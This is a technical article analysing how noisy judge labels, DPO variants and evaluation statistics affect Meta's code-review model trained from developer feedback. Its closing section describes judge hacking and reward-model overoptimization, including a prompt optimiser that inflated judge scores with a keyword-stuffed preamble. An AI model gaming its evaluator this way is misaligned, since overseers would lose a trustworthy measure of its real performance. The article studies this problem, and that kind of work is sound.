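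The threshold does little to reduce the share of uninformative pairs. It keeps 16% of pairs in which both issues are valid or both are invalid, so if half of all issues are valid, such pairs would still make up about 45% of the training set. On Meta's scale, two standard deviations within a tag are 3 to 5.6 points, so for some tags this threshold would rule out every comparison between two correct style remarks.

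### Soft labels

The last row of the table gives the best result because it uses the size of the gap as evidence. In the illustration, the verdict is right 65% of the time when the gap is one standard deviation, 77% when it is two and 86% when it is three. A team can pass this probability to DPO instead of a plain verdict. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) calls it a soft label, defined as an estimate $\hat{p}$ of the probability that people prefer the first output. The estimate can come from a vote among several people or from a model's scores.

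Let $\ell(a, b) = -\log\sigma(\beta[\rho(a)-\rho(b)])$ be the ordinary DPO loss with $a$ chosen and $b$ rejected. Conservative DPO (cDPO), an earlier method, mixes the loss for the label with the loss for its reverse:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = \hat{p}\,\ell(y_w, y_l) + (1-\hat{p})\,\ell(y_l, y_w).$$

Geometric DPO (GDPO) instead scales the margin inside the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(2\hat{p}-1)\,[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]\big).$$

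If a pair has a chance $\varepsilon = 1-\hat{p}$ of being the wrong way round, then $2\hat{p}-1 = 1-2\varepsilon$. At the start of training, cDPO and GDPO both weight each pair in proportion to this factor, as in the last row of the table. Later in training, with $\hat{p} = 0.67$ and $\beta = 0.1$, cDPO stops widening the gap between the two log ratios once it reaches about 7, and narrows it if it grows larger. GDPO keeps widening the gap, in ever smaller steps.

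An artificial problem with 100 possible actions shows why stopping can be a drawback. The training data had two peaks, one of them among low-reward actions. With cDPO, the policy reproduced the data, and its most likely action stayed in the low-reward region. With plain DPO and GDPO, the policy moved to high-reward actions. In tests on language models, GDPO also did better than training on ordinary labels, with the largest gains when most labels had only moderate confidence. A judge like Meta's would produce mainly such labels.

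But a language model supplied the soft labels in those tests, so the results don't show that the probabilities matched people's preferences. Meta's scores are not probabilities, so a team would have to check how often developers agree with the judge at each score gap. A judge that is confidently wrong about some type of remark would pass on that error with a high $\hat{p}$.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

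If a team knows only the overall flip rate, it can change the loss for all pairs in the same way. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reverse loss instead of adding it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\ell(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

On average, this equals the loss with correct labels. Let $\ell$ be the loss with the correct label and $\ell'$ the loss with the wrong one. A correct label occurs with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and contributes $(1-\varepsilon)\ell - \varepsilon\ell'$ to the numerator. A flipped label occurs with probability $\varepsilon$ and contributes $(1-\varepsilon)\ell' - \varepsilon\ell$. In the average, the $\ell'$ terms cancel, leaving $(1-2\varepsilon)\ell$, and dividing by the denominator, $1-2\varepsilon$, gives $\ell$.

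The correction increases the weight of every pair by adding $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to the factor that multiplies $\beta$ in DPO's update. With a flip rate of one third, a pair starts with a weight of $1.5\beta$ instead of $0.5\beta$. This restores the average strength of the signal, but it also triples the starting weight of flipped pairs, which train the model in the wrong direction, and it doesn't recover the information lost to the flips.

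Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining error. It is simplest for policies whose log probabilities depend linearly on $d$ parameters $\theta$, up to a normalising term:

$$\|\hat{\theta}_n - \theta^*\| = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\gamma\beta(1-2\varepsilon)}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\right).$$

Here $\hat{\theta}_n$ are the parameters learned from $n$ pairs and $\theta^*$ are the best ones. The distance between them gives more weight to directions along which the training pairs vary more. The constant $\gamma$ is a lower limit on the slope of $\sigma$ over the training pairs. Because $n$ appears under a square root, matching the bound for perfect labels takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs, the same factor as before.

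The bound gives a sufficient number of pairs, up to a constant, and a policy might need fewer. For neural networks, it also includes a term that doesn't shrink as pairs are added. The bound therefore supports the way the required number of pairs depends on the flip rate, but it can't be used to calculate how many pairs a 70-billion-parameter model needs. Turning it into a guarantee about the policy's reward also requires assuming that the SFT policy's outputs vary enough to cover everything the policy should learn about.

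The correction can fail in several ways:

- **The flip rate is uncertain.** If developers checked 200 pairs and disagreed with the judge on a third of them, the true rate could lie anywhere between about 27% and 40%. The factor $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ would then be anywhere from 2.2 to 4.9.
- **The loss has no lower limit.** Since the formula subtracts the reverse loss, it keeps falling as the policy separates the two outputs further. The theorem prevents this by limiting the size of the parameters. A large model that passes over a few thousand pairs several times has no such limit and could fit flipped labels ever more strongly.
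- **Flips are more common in some kinds of pair than in others.** The formula applies one rate everywhere, so it corrects too much in some places and too little in others.

### Experiments with flipped labels

Researchers usually test such methods by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews on 10,000 pairs. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, trained Pythia-2.8B on about 26,900 pairs of safer and less safe answers. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 pairs of general answers. The table shows the results for plain DPO.

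| Task and measure | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: average positivity, 0 to 1 | 0.99 | – | – | – | 0.88 |
| Safe answers: win rate | 44.2% | 45.1% | 43.2% | 41.8% | – |
| Safe answers: unsafe share (lower is better) | 57.1% | 60.8% | 66.3% | 69.1% | – |
| General answers: win rate against DPO without added flips | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% | – |

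The experiments used different tasks and measures. This accounts for much of the gap between these figures, which on their own suggest that flipped labels barely affect DPO in one experiment and harm it badly in another.

A model can learn the film review task despite many wrong labels. At a flip rate of 40%, 10,000 pairs carry about as much information as 400 perfect ones, which seems to be almost enough to teach a model to sound positive. The labels were also perfect before the flips, because the same automatic classifier defined the right answers and graded the results. Chowdhury and colleagues also removed pairs that the classifier scored almost equally. With the same flips, their corrected loss reached 0.99, while cDPO reached 0.83.

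In the safety experiment, adding 30% flips lowered the win rate by only 2.4 points, but DPO without added flips had raised it by only 4 points from the untrained model's 40.2%. DPO therefore kept about 40% of its gain. The share of unsafe answers shows a larger loss. DPO cut it from the untrained model's 73.3% by 16 points without added flips, but by only 4 points with 30% flips, about a quarter as much. These results are roughly in line with the formula, which predicts that 40% of the signal survives at that flip rate. However, a trained model's performance need not change in proportion to the signal, and chance can easily distort gains this small.

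Luo and colleagues compared each model directly with one trained on the same data without added flips, so their measure detects any loss. Their data probably already contained errors. If 20% of the original labels were wrong, adding 30% random flips would leave $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ of the signal. The team would then need 17 times as many pairs as with perfect labels, rather than the 6 times needed if the added flips were the only errors.

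When Luo and colleagues gave the corrected loss the true rate of added flips, its win rates were 49.4%, 46.6% and 40.0%. The correction recovered most of the win rate that plain DPO had lost at 10% flips, but only about a third of the loss at 30%. This fits the idea that a correction can restore the strength of the signal but not the missing information.

Liu and colleagues instead limit how much any pair can influence an update. After the first 30% of training, their method partly reverses the loss for a few pairs whose labels the policy strongly contradicts. It also softens the highest losses in each batch. With 30% added flips, it reached a win rate of 55.1% and an unsafe share of 22.1%, far better than plain DPO. But it also led by nearly 16 points without added flips, so most of its advantage doesn't come from robustness to them. Adding the flips lowered its win rate by 4.8 points, a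 larger drop than plain DPO's, though it started much higher.

### Why a judge's errors are worse than random flips

All of these experiments flipped labels at random, which harms DPO less than a real judge's errors would. A real judge's errors are systematic. They come from biases, such as a preference for long explanations or an assertive tone, that repeat across pairs.

Suppose that the worse remark sounds more assertive in a third of all pairs, and that the judge prefers the worse remark in 80% of those pairs but in only 10% of the rest. The overall flip rate is $\frac{1}{3}\times 0.8 + \frac{2}{3}\times 0.1 = 33\%$, the same as in the illustration for Meta's judge. But in the first group, the signal is $1 - 2 \times 0.8 = -0.6$, so DPO trains the model to prefer assertive remarks there, and more pairs strengthen that preference.

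The corrected loss doesn't help because, with $\varepsilon$ set to one third, it triples the average initial push in both groups, including the push in the wrong direction.

Luo and colleagues show the contrast in simulations where the true preference is known. Each comparison had 10 or 50 numerical features, and the true preference depended on a particular combination of them. They measured a method's error as the angle between the combination it learned and the true one. With 10% to 40% of labels flipped at random, DPO was off by 22 degrees on average, compared with 9 degrees for a model given the correct labels. When features are symmetrical, as they are here, random flips make DPO less confident but don't bias the direction it learns, so most of that error should shrink with more data.

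The researchers then concentrated the flips on comparisons with high values of a feature that had nothing to do with the true preference. This could represent a judge that gets confused by confident wording. When the features were skewed, the errors were:

| Flip rate | DPO | Corrected loss | Reliability-weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16° | 16° | 14° |
| 20% | 24° | 24° | 22° |
| 30% | 37° | 37° | 36° |
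| 40% | 58° | 58° | 59° |

The average for DPO was 34 degrees, compared with 22 degrees for random flips at the same rates. The corrected loss didn't change the direction. When the features followed a symmetrical bell curve instead, even these concentrated flips didn't turn DPO away from the correct direction, so the damage depends on both the data and the judge. The researchers tested feature-dependent flips only in these simulations and used random flips for their language models.

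Their paper also describes a case closer to a real judge, in which the judge consistently applies a preference that differs from the developers'. The judge then flips exactly the pairs on which the two preferences disagree, and the labels contain no sign of an error. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, a judge whose preference is 60 degrees off flips a third of the pairs. Nine times as many pairs would make up for random flips at that rate, but more pairs from this judge bring DPO closer to a policy that is also 60 degrees off.

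Meta's way of building pairs can multiply even an isolated mistake by the judge. One diff can supply 25 pairs that all compare the same two remarks, so if the judge consistently ranks those remarks in the wrong order, all 25 pairs are flipped.

### Can the policy spot the judge's mistakes?

Some recent methods use the policy to find wrong labels. The policy first trains on all pairs for a while. If most labels are right, it learns the general pattern, and a label that strongly contradicts that pattern is suspect.

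In reliability-weighted DPO, each pair has a weight between 0 and 1. At 1 the method fully trusts the label, at 0.5 it ignores the pair, and at 0 it reverses the label. Every pair starts at 1 and loses weight only if the policy clearly contradicts it. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) divides each pair's influence among three possibilities: the label is right, the label is wrong, or neither output is clearly better. It bases this split on how far the pair's margin is from the recent average. The loss then strengthens the label, reverses it or discourages a strong preference.

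Both methods work well despite random flips. In Luo and colleagues' language-model experiment, at flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, reliability-weighted DPO won 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1% of comparisons against DPO trained without added flips. *PLC-DPO* won 53.7%, 54.2% and 54.0%. Cho and colleagues report higher win rates for their own method, between 61.9% and 71.3%, but they tested it on about 80 prompts, so chance alone could move the result by 11 points.

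The evidence is weaker that the methods succeed by finding the flipped labels. Luo and colleagues knew which labels they had flipped, so they could check where the corrections went. For *PLC-DPO*, the share of the correction that fell on flipped pairs was 10%, 20% and 30%, exactly what random guessing would give. For reliability-weighted DPO, the share was 26% to 51%, better than guessing, but about half or more of the correction still fell on labels the researchers hadn't flipped. Both methods also beat plain DPO when the researchers flipped no labels.

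Cho and colleagues found more evidence that wrong labels can be detected. With 20% of labels flipped, their method gave a flipped pair a higher "wrong label" weight than an unflipped one about 73% of the time. Removing the option to reverse labels lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 51.6%. The two sets of results are hard to reconcile. Perhaps the method helps partly by reducing the influence of pairs that are hard for the policy to learn, whether or not their labels are wrong.

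One label per pair also limits what any such method can detect. Suppose developers would prefer output A 73% of the time. Luo and colleagues prove that someone who knew this figure exactly, and initially thought the label was equally likely to be flipped or not, would still be wrong 27% of the time about whether it was flipped. If developers would prefer A 95% of the time, the error falls to 5%. Such methods can therefore detect mistakes on clear cases, but mostly not on close calls.

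A more serious obstacle for Meta's system is that the policy may share the judge's mistakes. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their signal can fail when the policy and the reference model share systematic errors. Meta's policy, reference model and judge all come from the same Llama model. If that model overrates assertive remarks and the judge does too, the policy is unlikely to disagree with the judge.

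Label correction could even remove what the developers taught the judge. For example, their dislike of fussy docstring remarks might affect only a small share of pairs and conflict with what Llama learned elsewhere. A method that relies on the policy's general pattern could treat those correct labels as flipped.

Fresh verdicts from developers don't have this weakness, and a team that suspects a particular pattern needs few of them. If the judge is wrong on 80% of pairs with an assertive bad remark, there is about a 94% chance that developers' verdicts on 30 such pairs would show that it is wrong on them more often than right.

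## How much of the developers' feedback reached the trained model?

Wong and colleagues tested the finished policy on a benchmark of about 80 diffs. After SFT and DPO, the policy found about two more correct issues than the untrained Llama. The researchers then collected votes from the engineers who used the system. These votes were favourable, but they applied to the whole system, so DPO's contribution can't be determined from them.

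### A benchmark made from other models' reviews

The benchmark issues came from three leading models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reviewed 200 diffs that Wong and colleagues had kept out of training. An issue stayed in the benchmark only if the engineers agreed with its tag, line and explanation. About 80 diffs remained, with roughly two to four issues each.

A program scores a policy by comparing the issues the policy found with those in the benchmark. Two issues match if their tags are identical and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters then classifies their explanations as making the same point. The matches determine the policy's precision and its recall, which is the share of the benchmark's issues that the policy found.

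The team admits that the benchmark favours the three models used to build it. The engineers didn't add problems that all three had missed, so a correct remark that only Llama made counts as an error. The engineers could also see which model had raised each issue, and the team thinks this helped Claude in particular.

The benchmark also measures something slightly different from the beta testers' feedback. Engineers who agree that a docstring is incomplete confirm that the remark is correct, but the testers complained that such remarks weren't worth making. If the policy learned to leave them out, that could count against it on the benchmark.

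### Counting the issues

Multiplying each policy's precision by the number of issues it raised gives the approximate number of matches. The last two columns below come from this calculation, and the rest are Meta's averages over ten runs.

| Policy | Issues raised | Precision | Recall | Matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama | 138 | 11.28% | 8.14% | 15.6 | 122.4 |
| SFT | 130 | 11.14% | 7.62% | 14.5 | 115.5 |
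| DPO alone | 103 | 14.56% | 7.82% | 15.0 | 88.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 131 | 13.48% | 9.25% | 17.7 | 113.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 193 | 30.43% | 30.58% | 58.7 | 134.3 |
| GPT-4o | 233 | 24.33% | 29.53% | 56.7 | 176.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 134 | 32.77% | 22.53% | 43.9 | 90.1 |

Dividing the matches by the recall gives about 191 issues in the benchmark.

DPO alone mainly removed unmatched issues. The model raised 35 fewer issues than the untrained Llama but lost only about half a match. Dropping 35 issues at random would have lost about four matches. So DPO seems to have taught Llama to leave out some of its weaker remarks, although the model found no more of the benchmark's issues.

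The model trained with the full recipe found 2.1 more matches than the untrained Llama and raised nine fewer unmatched issues. It found 3.2 more matches than the model trained with SFT alone, while raising almost the same number of issues. SFT alone produced no gain, but Wong and colleagues suggest that it still helped the model imitate developers' preferences, which would explain why DPO worked better after SFT.

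Claude found 43 more matches than the untrained Llama, and the full recipe closed about 5% of that gap. The true gap is probably smaller, because the benchmark favours Claude.

The scores of the three commercial models also show how strict the matching is. Each of the 191 issues must have come from at least one of them originally, but when the team tested them, they found at most 159 in total, and fewer if they found any of the same ones. Some of the shortfall may come from models writing a different review each time, and some from the tags. A suggestion to move repeated code into a function could reasonably carry either "DedupeLogic" or "ExtractMethod", and the wrong choice makes a correct remark count as unmatched.

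### What ten averaged runs establish

A gain of two matches could easily be luck in a single run. Averaging ten runs helps, but it removes only part of the uncertainty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of noise. Prediction noise arises because a model gives different answers to the same question. Data noise arises because another equally good set of questions would have given a different score. With $K$ runs on $N$ questions, the standard error of the difference between models $A$ and $B$ is

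$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{data}} + V_{\text{pred}}/K}{N}},$$

where $V_{\text{data}}$ and $V_{\text{pred}}$ are the two variances of the difference on a single question. More runs shrink only the second term.

Wang found that on many tests, $V_{\text{data}} + V_{\text{pred}}$ is close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is one model's accuracy. For recall, with $p \approx 0.09$ and 191 issues, this rule gives a standard error of about 2 points for a single run. In the best case, all of this error comes from prediction noise, and averaging ten runs reduces it to about 0.65 points. The full recipe's lead in recall over the untrained Llama is 1.1 points, which is then 1.7 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Its lead over SFT is 1.6 points, or 2.5 standard errors, which would be significant. If half the variance is data noise, the two leads are only about 0.7 and 1.1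 standard errors.

Meta's case may be closer to the second calculation. By default, its models use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. If the benchmark runs also used it, the ten reviews of each diff would have been nearly identical, and averaging them would have achieved little. Something did vary between runs, because the match counts are fractional, but it might have been the small Llama model that compares explanations.

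Issues from the same diff also tend to succeed or fail together, so 191 issues carry less information than 191 independent questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for such clusters can more than triple standard errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that the usual error formulas are also unreliable on tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The calculations above are therefore probably too optimistic.

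None of the ten runs repeated the training. Meta reports one trained model per recipe, and training again with a different random seed might have produced one more or one fewer match. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed and, on one test, found significant differences more often than chance would produce. Wong and colleagues chose the DPO checkpoint at 400 steps, about one and a half passes through the pairs, because it gave the best evaluation result. If they used the benchmark to make that choice, some of the gain could come from selecting a checkpoint that scored well by chance.

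The ten runs make it unlikely that the gain was a fluke of one set of generated reviews. They don't show that the same method would help on another 80 diffs, or work as well if Meta trained the model again.

### The judge as a filter

Filtering with the judge and the hand-written rules increased precision far more than DPO did, but filtering doesn't change the policy. It can only remove issues the policy has already raised.

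Wong and colleagues' Claude-based version had lower precision, so they conclude that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without special training, is worse than their judge at telling valid issues from invalid ones. The counts in this table follow from the precision and recall figures.

| | Meta's system | Claude system |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, before and after filtering | 13.48% to 78.20% | 30.43% to 51.63% |
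| Recall, before and after filtering | 9.25% to 1.20% | 30.58% to 11.45% |
| Issues, before and after filtering | 131 to 2.9 | 193 to 42.4 |
| Matched issues that survive | 13% | 37% |
| Unmatched issues that survive | 0.6% | 15% |

The filtering results give the team's claim some support. Before filtering, Meta's policy raised more than six unmatched issues for every matched one. Afterwards, it had 3.6 matched issues for every unmatched one, so the filter increased the odds of a match about 23-fold. Claude's filter increased them only 2.4-fold, even though the benchmark favours Claude.

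However, one system filtered much more strictly than the other. If the scores of matched and unmatched issues in the Claude system are normally distributed with the same spread, the survival rates imply that their averages are 0.7 standard deviations apart. Under this assumption, a cut-off strict enough to lower Claude's recall to 1.20% would raise its precision to about 71%, and most of the 27-point gap between the systems would disappear.

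The remaining seven points mean little because Meta's system shows only about three issues per run of the whole benchmark. If these were the same three issues in every run and two of them matched, the exact 95% confidence interval for precision would be 9% to 99%. If the roughly 29 issues from all ten runs were independent, the interval would be about 60% to 92%, but repeated reviews of the same diffs are far from independent.

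The hand-written rules make it even harder to credit the judge for the results. Meta wrote many filters for particular tags and programming languages after seeing where its system went wrong. These rules probably suit Llama's mistakes better than Claude's. A cut-off chosen for one judge's scores may also be too lenient for another's.

Some developer complaints reached the filter through its prompt, without any training. In that prompt, Meta instructs the judge to reject a documentation issue if any docstring already exists, and to check that a variable is a divisor before accepting a warning about division by zero. The docstring instruction closely matches the beta testers' complaints. Part of the filter's success may therefore come from engineers who read the complaints and wrote a rule.

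A fair comparison would give both judges the same list of issues, switch off the rules and keep the same number of issues for each. Meta's judge may well be better than Claude, but Meta reports no such test, so this remains unproven.

ByteDance used a much less strict filter in a similar system. In *BitsAI-CR*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to find issues and another to reject the bad ones. On 1,397 test cases, the filter raised precision from 57.03% to 65.59% and lowered recall from 45.50% to 39.77%. This means it removed about 39% of the wrong comments and 13% of the correct ones, compared with over 99% and 87% for Meta's filter. A less strict filter was enough for ByteDance because its first model was already right more than half the time, according to the language model that graded both stages. Meta's policy had a precision of only 13%, so Meta had to discard nearly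 everything to show engineers mostly valid issues.

### About 60% helpful votes

In daily use, 60% of votes are thumbs up, plus or minus 10 percentage points. If that range is a 95% confidence interval for a single week, it implies about 92 votes a week.

The result suggests that the system as a whole is useful to many of the people who vote. It doesn't show what DPO added, because Wong and colleagues report no helpfulness rate for the same system with the untrained or SFT policy. The beta test of the SFT policy could have given a rough baseline, but they don't report its overall split between thumbs up and thumbs down.

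Engineers also see few of the issues the policy writes, only about 2% if the filter removes as much in daily use as on the benchmark. A better policy could give the filter better issues, but a good filter could also hide most of the difference between two policies.

At 92 votes a week, even a proper comparison would take a long time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that DPO had raised the helpfulness rate from 57% to 60%, a trial would need about 4,200 votes for each policy, or almost two years of voting. For a rise from 50% to 60%, it would need about 385 votes for each, or eight to nine weeks.

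Another Meta team did compare models in daily use. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that suggests code changes in response to reviewers' comments. The team deployed successive models and tracked how often code authors applied the suggestions. Their best fine-tuned Llama reached 19.7%, but the paper reports its lead over GPT-4o as 6.6 points in one place and 9.2 in another. A separate randomized trial compared showing suggestions with showing none. Reviewers who saw suggestions took over 5% longer because they stopped to check them. The delay disappeared when the team collapsed the suggestions for reviewers. The Code Quality Score team could use the same kind of trial to compare policies trained with and without DPO, applying the same filter to both.

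The results also depend on the measure. In a survey of 137 users at ByteDance, 74.5% approved of the system's reviews. Yet developers changed the flagged lines within a week for at most 26.7% of the comments they saw on Go code, compared with 35% to 46% for human reviewers' comments. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined developers' responses to 31,073 GitHub comments by CodeRabbit, a commercial reviewer. Developers accepted 36.4% and rejected 56.3%. Meta's 60% can't be ranked against these figures, because votes, replies and changed lines measure different things. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) similarly distinguishes between applying an edit, closing a discussion and repairing the problem.

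### Following the feedback from stage to stage

Final results can't show where the developers' feedback got lost. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) notes that a code change after an automated comment doesn't prove that the comment conveyed what a human reviewer originally wrote. The study therefore traces feedback from the original discussion, through the rule extracted from it and the later comment, to the outcome. Meta's published results allow only part of such a trace.

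| Stage | What Meta measured | What one can only infer |
|---|---|---|
| Developers react | Reactions to reviews of about 1,500 diffs | Whether other engineers share the testers' tastes |
| Llama filters and rewrites the critiques | About 1,600 examples kept | How many contain the developer's own reason |
| The judge trains | Agreement with thumbs: 62%, against 56% before | How much of the written reasons it learned |
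| A program builds pairs | About 8,400 pairs | The flip rate, and how much the same-tag rule discards |
| The policy trains with DPO | About three more matches than SFT | Whether it makes fewer of the remarks testers disliked |
| The judge and rules filter issues | Higher precision, much lower recall | How much of this is due to the judge |
| Engineers vote | About 60% helpful | How much of this is due to DPO |

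These figures measure different things on different samples, and a loss at one stage may not matter at the next, so they can't be multiplied to give a percentage of feedback transferred. For example, if Llama replaced a developer's reason with a poor one, the judge might still have learned the correct verdict from the thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

The judge's accuracy gives a rough idea of how much the developers could have contributed. If both figures in the table are right, half of the judge's lead over chance came from Llama's earlier training. The pairs would then have taught the policy something useful even without the beta test, so the three extra matches can't all be credited to developer feedback.

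It is harder to estimate how much feedback was lost between the judge and the policy. Under the same-tag rule, a policy that learned from the testers' complaints should raise about as many documentation issues as before, but fewer about docstrings that are merely incomplete. The published table gives only totals, but Meta could check this by classifying the issues that the SFT and DPO policies raised on the benchmark.

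The team could learn even more by tracing a few individual critiques. It could take a complaint such as the one about placement new and find other diffs that use the same C++ feature. Engineers could then check whether the judge now scores false memory-leak warnings lower than before, whether any of these warnings appear as rejected outputs in the pairs, and whether the trained policy still raises them. If the judge scored the warnings lower but none appeared as rejected outputs, the feedback would have been lost when the pairs were built. If they did appear and the policy still raised such warnings, it would have been lost during DPO.

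### The missing controls

Wong and colleagues take the benchmark result as a sign that training with a judge worked even with very limited data. To credit the developers' feedback, they would also need to know how well DPO works without it. The most useful control would be to score the same reviews with the untrained Llama, build pairs from those scores by the same rules, and train the SFT policy on them. If Meta's policy did better than this one, the difference would come from the developers' critiques. The team would need to rescore 50,000 existing reviews and run DPO once more, but would not need new feedback from developers. They should also adjust the threshold so that both judges supply the same number of pairs, since otherwise one policy might do better simply because it had more data.

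Experiments elsewhere suggest that the untrained judge could do well. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) trained the same policy on pairs from each of two judges. The policy's score on AlignBench, a test of Chinese-language answers, rose from 7.41 to 7.68 with GPT-4o as the judge and to 7.79 with the paper's own trained judge. The off-the-shelf judge thus produced about 70% of the improvement that the trained judge did. However, GPT-4o is a stronger model than the Llama that Meta started from, and the scores alone don't show whether the 0.11-point difference between the judges is reliable.

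*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) needed no judge. It paired answers from a model with 3 billion parameters with answers from a model half that size, and always marked the larger model's answer as chosen. When GPT-4o labelled the pairs instead, the trained policy performed about equally well on all but one test. This rule wouldn't work for Meta, whose outputs all come from one policy, but the result shows that DPO can improve a model without detailed judgement of the outputs.

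A second control would keep Meta's pairs but choose the winner of each at random. This would show whether training on single issues changes the policy regardless of which one is better, and might help explain why DPO alone reduced the number of issues. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) used a similar test, shuffling the weights that marked which responses people preferred and leaving the rest of the training unchanged. The real weights strengthened the model's preference for those responses more than any of 40 shuffled versions.

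Random labels don't always fail so clearly. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes reinforcement learning experiments in which random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama models trained on random rewards improved little or got worse, so the same effect is less likely at Meta, but only a control with random labels could rule it out.

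The team could also train judges on 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 critiques, then train a policy with each judge. If the policies improved as the number of critiques grew, that would be good evidence that developer feedback was reaching them. If 200 critiques worked as well as 1,600, the judge might have learned little more than the output format or a general strictness. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) shows how to test a judge with different amounts of data. It trained a model to predict human ratings using random subsets of 741 conversations, and repeated this 50 times to average out lucky selections. Performance was already reasonable with 20% of the conversations and had levelled off by 80% to 100%.

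Training a separate policy for every judge takes a lot of compute. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this the strongest test but uses a tournament instead, in which each judge picks the best of eight answers. Meta could do something similar with the ten reviews it already has for each diff. The trained and untrained judges would each pick the best review, and developers would assess the issues raised in both without knowing which judge picked which review. This would show whether the critiques made the judge better at selecting reviews, but not whether DPO passes that improvement on to the policy.

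The benchmark's 80 diffs are too few for the controls that do train new policies. Suppose that two policies differ by 1.1 points in recall, as the full recipe and the untrained Llama did, and that 8% of the benchmark's issues are found by only one of the two. With one run per policy, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 5,100 independent issues, or about 2,100 diffs at the benchmark's average number of issues per diff. Averaging several runs would lower that number, and a larger difference would lower it much more.

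## What happens when a model is trained to please a judge?

Suppose a judge wrongly approves one kind of bad review comment, perhaps because it sounds confident and names a coding rule. A policy trained on that judge's scores will produce more of these comments. This is called judge hacking, where the policy learns to score higher without getting better by the standard the judge is meant to apply. It doesn't require any intention to deceive, because training raises the probability of whatever scored well, including outputs that scored well by mistake.

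*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote a model's prompt to raise the scores a judge gave the model's explanations. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser made the model start every explanation with a fixed preamble full of them. The scores rose, but the preamble added nothing of substance.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect under controlled conditions. They let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for people and used its labels to train a second reward model, the proxy. They then optimised against the proxy and tracked the gold score. In reinforcement learning, the gold score follows a curve of the form

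$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at $\log d = a/b - 1$ and is back at zero when $d$ is $e \approx 2.7$ times as large. A policy that moves to about 7.4 times the best KL divergence has therefore lost everything it gained.

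### What a fixed set of pairs prevents

DPO gives a policy fewer chances to exploit the judge than online reinforcement learning does. Meta's judge scored 50,000 reviews, all written by the SFT policy, before DPO began. If the policy later produced a new phrasing that the judge would overrate, no preference pair would reward it. In online reinforcement learning, the judge scores new outputs at every step, so an overrated phrasing earns a reward, becomes more common and can develop further.

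Training on fixed pairs still passes on to the model any error that repeats across them. DPO's loss also depends only on outputs that appear in the pairs, so it can't penalize a policy for favoring other outputs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. There are three possible outputs, and the data contains only the first two, once in each order. The loss is equally low for a policy that splits its probability between those two and for one that puts nearly all of it on the third.

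The researchers also looked for the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues had described. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those in the dataset. As the policies moved away from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. When the constraint keeping them close to the reference model was weak, most runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately.

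GPT-4's verdicts are only a proxy for people's, but newer models show the same pattern. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained several models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with DPO. Win rates against the initial model rose during the first few passes through the training data and then dropped sharply. The best stopping point ranges from a fraction of a pass to several, so Meta's one and a half passes could be before or after its own peak.

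### Why repeated rounds bring the problem back

After one round of DPO, a team may sample outputs from the new policy, have the same judge score them, build new preference pairs and train again. The judge is then scoring outputs partly shaped by its earlier mistakes. With many short rounds, this process is close to online reinforcement learning.

The solution to the RLHF problem shows how the pressure builds up. If each round reaches its optimum and the latest policy becomes the next reference model, the policy after $k$ rounds is

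$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,k\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original policy and $r$ is the reward implied by the judge's verdicts. This is the same as one round with $\beta$ divided by $k$, so five rounds at Meta's 0.1 pull the policy towards its origin only as strongly as one round at 0.02. If one round doubles the odds of an overrated phrasing against a plain one, five rounds multiply them by 32.

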